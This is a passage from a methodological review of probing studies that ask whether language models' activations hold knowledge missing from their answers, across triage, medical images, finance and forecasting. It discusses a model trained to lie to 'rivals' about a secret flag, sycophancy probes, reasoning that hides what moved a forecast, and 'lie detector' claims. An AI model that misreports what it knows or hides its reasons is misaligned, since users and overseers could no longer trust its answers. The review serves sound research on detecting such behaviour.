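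The reported 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does is the difference between an AUROC of 98.2% and a sensitivity of 45.1%. These are different quantities, so subtracting one from the other is not a valid way to measure the gap. If the model raised the alarm on every case, its sensitivity would be 100% and the gap would be slightly negative, even though its answers would be useless.

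For a like-for-like comparison, the AUROC of the model's yes-or-no answers can be calculated as the average of their sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign cases correctly identified as benign). This gives (0.451 + 0.844)/2, or 0.65. The model's answers were right on 281 of 400 cases, or 70%, and the best probe was right on 96%. So a large gap remains after the correction, if the other two numbers can be trusted.

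### The scoring and the source of the cases

The first of those numbers depends on the list of phrases. The software counted "contact your provider" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider", the natural wording when addressing a care coordinator. Also, 21 of the hazards concern privacy, and a good answer to those may mention neither an ambulance nor a doctor. When Basu and colleagues rescored the same answers with a refined parser, it counted 105 hazards as detected, and sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%. About half of the 79 apparent misses therefore came from the scoring.

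The probe's number has a different problem. A physician wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and the other 200 are real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The two sources have very different shares of hazards:

| Source | Hazards | Benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

Consider a classifier that can only tell invented cases from real ones, and that gives every invented case the higher score. Of the 144 × 256 possible pairs of a hazard and a benign case, it gets 132 × 188 in the right order. It ties on the pairs that share a source, and each tie counts as half:

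$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{132 \times 188 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(132 \times 68 + 12 \times 188)}{144 \times 256} = \frac{24{,}816 + 5{,}616}{36{,}864} \approx 0.83$$

Without using any medical knowledge, this classifier would get 320 of the 400 cases right (80%), which is better than the model's own answers under the original scoring.

The probe's AUROC of 0.982 is well above 0.83, so it detects more than the source of each case. But it may not need much of the model's processing. The AUROC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer Basu and colleagues measured, and the remaining layers added less than 0.02. Activations at that early layer still mostly reflect individual words, and averaging them over the input gives something close to a count of each word. A text-only baseline would probably have done nearly as well as the probe, but the paper does not include one. It also does not split the probe's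 results by source, though reporting the AUROC within the 200 physician-written cases would have been an easy check.

### Four attempts to correct the model

Most of the paper is about whether the internal signal can be used to correct the answers. Basu and colleagues counted the missed hazards each method fixed and the correct detections it lost.

| Method | Misses fixed | Correct detections lost |
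| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first attempt used a different model, Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs designed so that its computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts. A user can turn each concept up or down. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard. The setting they report as best turned those concepts off, although turning them up should have helped if they represented the hazard. Turning off random concepts instead fixed more misses. The method disturbed the model, flipping answers in both directions,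 and it lost more correct detections than it fixed misses.

In their second attempt, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, each meant to have one meaning. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and held the top 20 at a high level while Qwen wrote its answer. This neither corrected nor introduced any errors, even at double strength. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But passing activations through an imperfect autoencoder would normally change at least a few answers by itself, so the edit may never have taken effect.

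The third and fourth attempts use almost the same method. Both take the average activations for hazards that Qwen had detected, subtract the average for hazards it had missed, and add the difference at the last token while the model writes. The third, activation patching, does this at layer 22, and the fourth does it at layer 23 with what the paper calls a truthfulness separator vector. Only strengths above 1 helped. At a strength of 1, patching fixed six misses and lost six detections, the separator vector fixed five and lost five, and a random direction fixed seven and lost seven.

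The best result, 19 fixed and 4 lost, raises the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144 (56%). That figure is probably optimistic. The researchers computed the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, and they did not test a random direction at strength 10. (At strength 5, a random direction made results worse.) Their counts cover only the hazards, so a change that made the model recommend urgent care for everyone would look like an improvement. Some of the 19 fixes may also be only changes in how the model phrased its answer, since the refined parser recovered 40 hazards, about half of the original misses, without any change to the model.

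### Medical images: 57% when prompted, 86% when probed

*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on multiple-choice questions about medical images. The probe reads the activations at the last input token, after the model has processed the image, question and options, and predicts which option is correct.

The largest gaps are on PathVQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about pathology images. When prompted, Gemma-4B, a small Google model, answered 57.0% of 500 questions correctly, and guessing would get about 50%. The probe on the same model got 86.4%. On two sets made up mostly of radiology questions, the prompted model scored 61.7% and the probe 79.8% (SLAKE), and the prompted model scored 52.5% and the probe 72.2% (VQA-RAD).

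Awkwardly worded answers explain only part of the gap. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also compared the probabilities that three models assigned to each option, which removed the effect of wording. Average accuracy over the three datasets rose from 59.8% to 64.4%, still far below the probes' 78.6%. The order of the options also affected some written answers. The accuracy of InternVL3-1B's written answers changed by 10.5 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, while the probe's accuracy changed by 2.1 points.

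The probe had up to 1,000 labelled examples from the same dataset, and the prompted model had none. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this. They also fine-tuned two models on each dataset's training questions and compared written answers with probes again, which the evidence-grade study did not do. On PathVQA, where the gap had been most striking, the written answers caught up with the probe. The probe stayed ahead on the other two sets, by 84.7% to 79.5% on SLAKE and by 70.3% to 59.5% on VQA-RAD.

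### How much can a probe get from the question alone?

Medical image questions often contain clues to their answers. If most questions of the form "Is there evidence of …?" have the answer "no", a classifier can learn that without using any image. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested for this on two models by replacing every image with a black square and retraining the probe.

| Accuracy | Llama-3.2-11B, SLAKE | Llama-3.2-11B, VQA-RAD | Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD |
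| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written answer, with image | 69.9% | 68.1% | 76.6% | 69.6% |
| Probe, with image | 82.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Probe, black square | 67.2% | 68.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% |

The image adds 7 to 16 points to the probe's accuracy, so the probe uses it. However, on VQA-RAD, a probe that never saw an image was about as accurate as the models' written answers with the image. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from patterns in how people wrote the questions, which an untrained model has had no chance to learn.

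The paper reports no such control for PathVQA, where the gap is largest, and other work gives reason for concern about that dataset. *NeuroQA* (2026) reports an image-free score of 63.3% on PathVQA's yes-or-no questions, higher than Gemma-4B scored with the images. That figure is the better of two results, one from a Gemini model that saw only the text and one from always giving the most common answer for each type of question. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model scored 62% on 100 PathVQA questions whether it saw the right images or shuffled ones.

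Training can make this much worse. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) describes a pathology assistant, SlideChat, that answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the microscope slide and 74.4% without it. The language model it was built on scored 43.5% without the slide. SlideChat had learned regularities in its training data that let it answer without the slide, and a probe trained on 1,000 labelled examples could do the same on a smaller scale.

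No one in these studies trained a question-only classifier on PathVQA, so it is unknown how much of the 86% comes from the wording of the questions. The probes' scores are suspiciously similar, between 82% and 87% for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Even the probe on LLaVA-V0-7B, an early model whose written answers were at chance, scored 84.6%. A regularity in the questions would produce this pattern, although similar image encoders might too. The probes also don't transfer to other datasets. One trained on PathVQA with InternVL3-1B fell from 82% to 57% on each of the other two datasets.

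### Endoscopy: the same wrong answer eight times out of ten

Checking whether repeated answers agree fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) showed Lingshu-32B, a medical model from Alibaba, an image of the cecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine. It answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples and "Cecum" in the other two. A detector based on disagreement scored the wrong answer 0.105, where 1 means complete contradiction, and so rated it as reliable.

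The benchmark compares nine ways of detecting wrong answers, on five models and 4,392 test questions. Two compare repeated samples, six use token probabilities (two of them combined with repeated samples), and one, ReXTrust, is a trained classifier that reads activations from the middle layer. ReXTrust had the highest AUROC on every model, ranging from 0.799 to 0.930. On Lingshu-32B it reached 0.914, while the next-best method reached 0.747. The detector that measures disagreement between samples scored 0.428 on that model, worse than guessing, because the model's wrong answers were often more consistent than its right ones. About 20% of Lingshu's wrong answers recurred in at least eight of ten samples, compared with 9% across all five models.

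Lawal and colleagues do not quite show that reading activations catches the errors that repeated sampling misses. They don't give ReXTrust's score for the "Colon" answer, or its AUROC for the repeated errors as a group. ReXTrust probably catches some of them, given its high overall AUROC, but that figure could come largely from the other errors.

ReXTrust also had up to 2,400 labelled answers per model for training, while none of its eight competitors was trained on this dataset. Each image comes with 12 structured questions, so a trained detector could learn which kinds of question a model usually gets wrong, and the benchmark has no question-only baseline to test for this. The labels are also strict. Another model, GREEN, compared each answer with an expert-checked reference, and any score below perfect counted as a hallucination (an answer that the image does not support). Calling a cecum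 "colon" is imprecise, but some clinicians might consider it nearly right.

### Finance: errors that survive eight repetitions

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, isolates the repeated errors and tests on them directly. The questions come from FinQA, a dataset built from large American companies' financial filings. To answer each one, the model must find one to three figures and calculate something from them, such as a percentage change. Software compares the result with the reference answer, allowing a 2% difference and treating 0.05 and 5% as equal.

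Three open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters each answered about 6,100 questions. For every wrong answer and a random sample of the right ones, Wang then had the model answer the same question eight more times, and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Confident wrong answers made up 19% of all answers for Qwen3-8B, 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

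The probe averages the activations over the tokens of the model's written answer, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. Wang chose the layer in advance. Wang compared the probe with three scores based on token probabilities, P(True) (the self-check that Kadavath and colleagues introduced), and a combination of these four scores trained on the same labels as the probe. Wang kept questions about the same filing together in either the training or the test portion, so that the probe could not benefit from having seen the document.

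| AUROC among confident FinQA answers | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the written answer | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |
| Probe before any answer exists | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Trained combination of output scores | 0.646 | 0.540 | 0.646 |
| Best single output score | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |

The probe outperforms the trained combination by 0.11 to 0.16, a difference that sampling error does not explain. The gap is largest when the model reads the right figures but applies the wrong operation or gets the sign wrong. It is small or absent when the model is unsure of its answer, where the output scores are still informative.

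For a firm with limited time for checking, the benefit is moderate. Qwen3-8B gets about 300 of every 1,000 answers wrong. A reviewer who checks 200 of the 1,000 at random finds about 60 errors, compared with about 114 when using the trained combination to rank the answers and about 135 when using the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reviewer finds the same share of errors with either ranking.

Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random parameters, and it reached an AUROC of 0.625 in a pilot with 800 questions. Even a random network preserves features of the text, such as its length or topic, that a probe can use. This makes 0.625 a better baseline than 0.5 for these numbers. The probe on the trained model still beats it, though by a smaller margin.

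In the second row of the table, most of the advantage is available before the model has written anything, so much of the signal must concern the question. The probe may be detecting how hard the question is, as Kadavath and colleagues warned about their own classifier. The answer adds a further gain of about 0.04 in two of the three models.

Results on a second dataset, TAT-QA, are weaker. The probe beat the best single score by 0.06 to 0.12, but there were only 44 to 74 confident errors per model, and two of the three differences could be due to chance. A probe trained on one dataset scored 0.07 to 0.16 lower on the other and typically did worse there than the output scores. Wang did not test a classifier that reads the question and the written reasoning as text, so the word-count objection is unanswered here too. Wang also never asked the models to state a confidence in words or numbers,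 so the study shows only that activations hold information missing from the output probabilities.

### Forecasting: the same ranking on a better scale

The forecasting study does include a stated number. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, worked mainly with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained to predict news events. The model receives a question, usually with a few news articles, and writes its reasoning, a short answer and the probability that the answer is right. One question asked where a rapper charged with a terror offence would first appear in court. (The answer was Westminster Magistrates' Court.)

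The stated probabilities were too high at the upper end. Over 302 questions with ten runs each, forecasts given a probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those given about 75% were right 44% of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe trained to predict whether the forecast would prove correct.

But the two were equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probability. This model's stated probability therefore contains as much usable information as the probe extracts, but on a distorted scale that rescaling could largely correct. Sarfati and colleagues didn't include rescaled probabilities in the forecasting comparison, but they did in a side experiment on competition mathematics. There, for a model trained to state calibrated confidence,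 the rescaled probabilities had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

Two general-purpose models without the forecasting training gave stronger evidence of a gap. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 0.768 and 0.669. Some of the probe's lead came from cases where the reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability, which the probe could detect. After the researchers removed those cases, the probe still led by 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air, but its lead for GLM-4.7-Flash shrank to 0.055, which may be due to chance. The stated probabilities had very large calibration errors of 0.255 and 0.287, compared with 0.102 and 0.054 for the probes.

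### When the forecast moves and the reasoning does not

The written reasoning is also a kind of stated answer, since a reader may use it to see which evidence mattered. To test whether it shows this, Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it does between ordinary repeated runs.

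The true rate of hidden influence may be lower. The researchers averaged each probability over only three runs, and the model's output varies between runs, so some five-point shifts must be chance. These would look exactly like cases where the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. The researchers don't report how often such shifts occur when nothing has been removed.

Adding evidence gave a more reassuring result because, although the model was easy to mislead, its reasoning usually showed what had misled it. When the researchers inserted one fabricated article, the model adopted and cited it on 81% of 489 questions. It adopted the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.5%.

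Sarfati and colleagues also describe their probe as a lie detector, because its output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of all the cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning did not change. This description overstates what the probe can reveal. A reader can already see that the forecast moved by comparing the two stated probabilities. The reasoning does not mention which article moved the forecast, and the probe's output, a single estimate of correctness, does not identify the article either.

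A further experiment suggests that the reasoning can be a poor guide because, for many questions, the forecast is largely settled before the model starts to explain it. The researchers made a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, answer immediately without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

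### The five studies side by side

None of the five studies tested legal questions or the closed models that many professionals use. The table gives one result from each study, and the last column gives that result's main weakness as evidence of a gap between the model's activations and its answers.

| Task | Model | Internal measure | Stated or output measure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
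| Triage (Basu and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 7B | AUROC 0.982 | 45% of hazards detected, 73% with a better parser | The source of a case alone gives an AUROC of 0.83 |
| Pathology images (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) | Gemma-4B | 86.4% correct | 57.0% correct | No question-only control on this dataset |
| Endoscopy (Lawal and colleagues) | Lingshu-32B | AUROC 0.914 | AUROC 0.747, token probabilities | Only the activation detector had training on this dataset |
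| Finance, confident answers (Wang) | Qwen3-8B | AUROC 0.766 | AUROC 0.646, trained output scores | Does not transfer to a second dataset |
| Forecasting (Sarfati and colleagues) | Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Calibration error 0.044 | Calibration error 0.093 | Equal AUROC, and no rescaled stated probability |

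## Does a readable internal signal show that the model knows?

A simple interpretation of the results in triage, imaging and finance is that the model knew the right answer and withheld it. Interpreting them this way means drawing four conclusions from one measurement.

1. A probe predicts a property, such as whether a claim is true, for texts outside its training data.
2. So the activations carry information about the property.
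3. So the model represents the property.
4. So the model knows it.
5. So when the model's answer omits or contradicts it, the model is withholding it.

If the test data is clean, the probe's score is nearly enough to show that the activations contain the information. But this conclusion is weak, because the model computes its activations from the text, so they contain most of what the text does. So far, "represents" has meant only that the information is present. The argument needs a stronger sense, in which the model's own processing has singled out this property rather than something that correlates with it. Knowing requires at least that the information can affect what the model does. Withholding requires that the model could have given the information and that something other than inability kept it out of the answer.

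Researchers have often treated these as the same thing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, found that researchers took good probe scores as evidence of the quality of a model's representations, how readable the information was, or even how the model did its task, often without defining the terms.

### The words may already give the answer away

If a model's activations preserved its input perfectly, a powerful enough probe could learn any task from them by doing the computation itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Their ordinary task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels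 are random, a probe can do well only by memorising them.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe made from a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The real scores are almost identical, but the network's is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network did nearly as well on labels unrelated to grammar. They call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

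Control tasks suit properties of single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that random labels make an unnatural task, at which a probe that only memorises would do best. For clinical claims or patient messages, researchers more often shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. This is a much weaker check, because a probe that has learned only vocabulary will pass it.

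*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes a probe that sorted written descriptions into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy. Guessing would score 10.0%, and the shuffled-label control scored 10.6%. But a classifier that saw only word counts scored 54.6%, and a probe on the model's initial word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, scored 54.5%. The model's processing therefore accounts for about 9 points of the probe's 54-point lead over guessing.

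In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the text-only baseline is the same as the probe except that its input is counts of words or short runs of characters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text-only classifier and the strategy of always giving the most common answer. Tayebi Arasteh's evidence-grade probes don't meet this standard, since word counts beat all of them.

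For other properties, the gap between probes and word counts varies. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used probes to detect answers that flatter the user's views. Word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC for a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model. For classifying text as positive or negative, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from word counts, which don't capture that "not bad" is praise. The same paper shows that using too few labelled examples can easily make a baseline too weak. In detecting toxic text, word counts scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

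When a probe beats the word-counting baseline, the model's processing has made the property easier to read. The activations cannot hold more information about the property than the input text does, because a fixed model computes them from that text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) takes this point from information theory. The sentence "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" contains everything a geographer needs to judge it, but a word counter contains no geographical knowledge.

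### A low score can mislead as well

Garg proposes reading every probe score against a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg trained small models to do a meta-analysis, combining the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a model has to infer how much their true effects differ from one another. A probe for the studies' total precision had an *R*² of 0.64, meaning that it explained 64% of the variation in that precision. The floor was 0.01 and the ceiling 0.82, so the probe covered 0.63/0.81, or 78%, of the gap between them. On a second set of studies, where sampling noise dominated, the probe's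 *R*² fell to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, to 0.47, and the floor rose to 0.09. The probe therefore covered 0.31/0.38, or 82%, of the gap, so its lower *R*² doesn't show that the representation was worse.

Nobody has estimated a ceiling for clinical evidence grades. It may be low, because many of the clinical claims contain too little information to grade. Tayebi Arasteh's modest scores therefore do not show that models lack information about evidence strength. Garg applied text-only floors to four well-known claims about what language models represent (geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and users' demographics). Some of these claims held up, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

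### A probe can follow something that goes along with truth

Even if the probe does beat the text, it may be detecting a different property from the one it is meant to detect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that in a model's early layers, a direction that seemed to mark true statements mostly reflected polarity, meaning whether the sentence was affirmative or negated. Such a direction classifies "Paris is in France" correctly but gets "Paris is not in France" backwards. At layer 7, polarity explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, compared with about 10% for a direction that worked on both kinds of sentence.

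In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a Gemma model by rewarding it for telling allies the true value of a secret flag and telling rivals the opposite. The prompt states whether the flag is 0 or 1, and the user says whether they are an ally or a rival. After training, the model gave a false answer in every rival trial tested. With allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one.

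When Jayabahu tested that probe on conversations with rivals, its AUROC for the true value was 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still there. The first probe's score had mostly followed what the model was supposed to answer. A researcher who used only that probe might easily have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. However, the flag appears in the prompt, so the second probe may be detecting a retained copy of it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples.

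Two of the labels in the clinical studies similarly overlap with other features of the data. Most of the claims labelled "high" in Tayebi Arasteh's study share a format, and most of the triage hazards come from invented cases.

### Recall is easier to read than truth

Cheang and colleagues tested what probes detect when a model answers factual questions. They gave two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and sorted the wrong answers into two kinds. They call the answer "Chicago" an associated hallucination, because the model is probably drawing on a strong association between Obama and Chicago. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has little to draw on, as when it says that an obscure person named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

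To tell associated errors from unassociated ones, the researchers blocked the model's later computation from reading the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

A probe on the last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. Token probabilities did well on unassociated errors but no better than guessing on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling a stored association, which it may do even when the association doesn't answer the question.

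Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the researchers picked errors that depended heavily on the subject's name, as correct answers do. But they found the same pattern when they disturbed other parts of the computation, which they had not used for sorting. The 0.69 is still above chance, so some information about correctness remains, and "mainly" is a fair word for the finding.

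A probe could have a good average score and still miss most associated errors, because these were only 16% of Llama's errors overall. They were more common for well-known subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were of the kind that probes detect poorly. A natural medical example would be a famous drug that failed in a trial for a disease it seemed suited to, although the study did not test medical questions.

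### How much do activations add to what is visible outside?

An accurate probe can still add nothing for someone who already has the model's answer, its token probabilities and a few repeated samples. To measure how much a probe adds, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first trained a classifier on five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, its length and format, its text, the probabilities and agreement between samples, and the prompt. They then added a score from the activations and checked how much the AUROC improved.

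Both of their tasks concern computer security. In one, the model has to recall the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and the classifier predicts whether the model made the identifier up. The other is a multiple-choice test. The last column below gives each gain as the share of wrongly ordered pairs that adding the activations corrected.

| Model and task | AUROC without activations | With activations | Gain | Wrongly ordered pairs corrected |
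| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

Activations helped about equally on the two tasks, measured by the share of misranked pairs they corrected. Li and colleagues summarise the gains as about 0.004 for the identifier task and 0.039 for the other, but the identifier task left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the identifier string alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and the test data.

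Activations alone scored 0.944 on Qwen's identifiers, but most of the same information was available without looking inside the model, so the score doesn't by itself show that the model knows when it is inventing things. The text of a model's answer can also contain some of the information that activations provide. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and when Li and colleagues added the explanations to the baseline, the gain from activations fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Wang's finance study combined output scores but did not include the text, so some of its probe's lead might disappear if the text were added.

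Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, compared probes with a baseline drawn from other models. They gave six models 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese and asked for the word each one defined. They tested several ways to predict whether a model would fail on a word. Probes on the model's own activations had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.72. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted failure better, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93.

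The other models' failures show only that the word is hard and contain no information about the internal state of the model in question. Even four simple features, including the word's length and how common it is, beat every probe on the Chinese words. Xia and colleagues infer that the probe mostly detects difficulty shared across models, and Kadavath and colleagues had suspected the same of their own classifier. The comparison makes this likely but does not prove it, since a less accurate score can still contain information that a more accurate one lacks. The direct test would be to combine the two scores, as Li and colleagues did with their baseline.

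The probe can still be useful. It takes a single run of one model, while the consensus takes five other models, and a hospital that only wants a warning doesn't need to know what the probe detects. But a signal that tracks difficulty is poor evidence that a model has detected an error in its own answer.

### Better evidence for something inside

Some signals pass tests that we would expect them to fail if they reflected only word counts or stand-ins. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used 40 datasets, each targeting a different construction, to train probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It tested each probe on the other 39 datasets. Probes did better when the training and test sentences were similar in length or shared words, but a general signal of grammaticality remained after the researchers removed the contribution of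 similarity.

Jayabahu also reports a signal that persists when the instructions are reworded. A probe trained on one version of the instructions predicted the true value of the flag under 14 other versions, without retraining, with an AUROC of at least 0.875. Retraining the probe for each version gave scores as low as 0.080, so the apparent instability came from the retraining.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes predicted a model's upcoming decision only modestly better than a text-only baseline before the model had reasoned, and much better afterwards. However, the baseline used only the prompt. A fairer baseline would also use the reasoning, which may state the decision outright.

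In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that models use an internal signal of confidence. They asked models four-option factual questions and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match actual accuracy. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. Its confidence in the first run predicted when it would abstain, and this effect was about ten times larger than that of the question's difficulty or topic. An extra 0.1 of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

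To test for a causal effect, they steered Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 on which that preference was slight. They added or subtracted this difference while the model processed 500 new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

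Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the real answers. That analysis is close to circular. The model picked whichever option had the highest probability, so a shift in probability from abstaining to the other four options is almost the same as abstaining less. The steering direction has a similar problem. The researchers built it from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may partly be a direction for choosing option 5, the abstain option.

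In one experiment, confidence measured before models could abstain predicted whether they later did. In the other, intervening in the middle layers changed how often they abstained. Each result strengthens the other, and together they make it likely that models use something like confidence when deciding whether to answer.

But Gemma appears to act on how confident it is, without separate information about whether it is right. Its activations just before it answered predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59. After controlling for the study's two measures of confidence, the remaining information about correctness predicted abstention at about chance level (0.51).

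### Present, used and withheld

Information can be present in a model without affecting its output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the models' activations. In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations. The properties that probes read most accurately were not necessarily the ones whose loss hurt the model most. Probes do sometimes find information that a model uses, however. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations, which improved its handling of subject-verb agreement. A probe's accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the model uses the information.

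A model can also fail to produce information that is present and usable. Xia and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to name the view that countries should manage their international relations without seeking input from others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. It picked the correct word, "unilateralism", when shown four options in every order, and produced it in all 20 attempts when told that the word began with "u".

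Across all the English words that models had failed to name, the success rate was 11% on a plain retry, 62% when the model was given the first letter, and 5% when it was given a wrong first letter. The hint both prompts recall and narrows the search, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects. Still, this is better evidence of knowledge than a probe score, because the model itself produces the word. The model gave the wrong word at first because it could not retrieve the right one without help, so it would be odd to call the error withholding.

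Jayabahu's trained model comes much closer to withholding. It gives allies the correct value of the flag almost every time and always gives rivals the opposite, although the two prompts differ by one word. The model can state the value, and its training rewarded it for misreporting to rivals. Its behaviour and training are the evidence for withholding, and the probe adds little. Even here, Jayabahu claims only that the truth is readable and makes no claim about what the model believes.

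Lying usually means asserting something one believes to be false in order to mislead. A probe score establishes neither the belief nor the aim, so "lie detector" is too strong a name for the forecasting probe built by Sarfati and colleagues. A clinical model that calls weak evidence "high" may simply be defaulting to a common grade, interpreting the scale differently from the researchers, or not using in its later layers the information held in its middle layers. Withholding would be the better explanation only if someone found conditions in which the same model grades the same claims correctly, and showed that those conditions change its reason to answer and not its ability.

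### Controls for a convincing claim

None of the studies in medicine, finance or forecasting described so far passes all of these tests. The last two tests apply only to the stronger claims that a model uses or withholds information.

- **Same text, same labels.** A text-only classifier gets as many labelled examples as the probe and reads everything the model has read and written. The result to report is the probe's lead over that classifier.
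- **New material.** The probe works on sources, topics and wordings outside its training data, and the researchers choose the layer without using the test items. Xia and colleagues had probes that seemed to tell two kinds of failure apart, with AUROCs of up to 0.71, until they chose the layer this way and the signal largely vanished.
- **Stand-ins pulled apart.** The data include cases where the property and its likely substitutes disagree, such as a true answer that nobody expects or a familiar association that is wrong.
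- **Added value.** The probe improves on the visible outputs combined, and on how often other models fail at the same item.
- **Intervention.** Changing the signal changes the answer in the predicted direction, by more than a random change of the same size does.
- **Ability to answer.** The model states the information correctly under some other condition, in the same format.

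## What does a model's stated confidence in a medical answer track?

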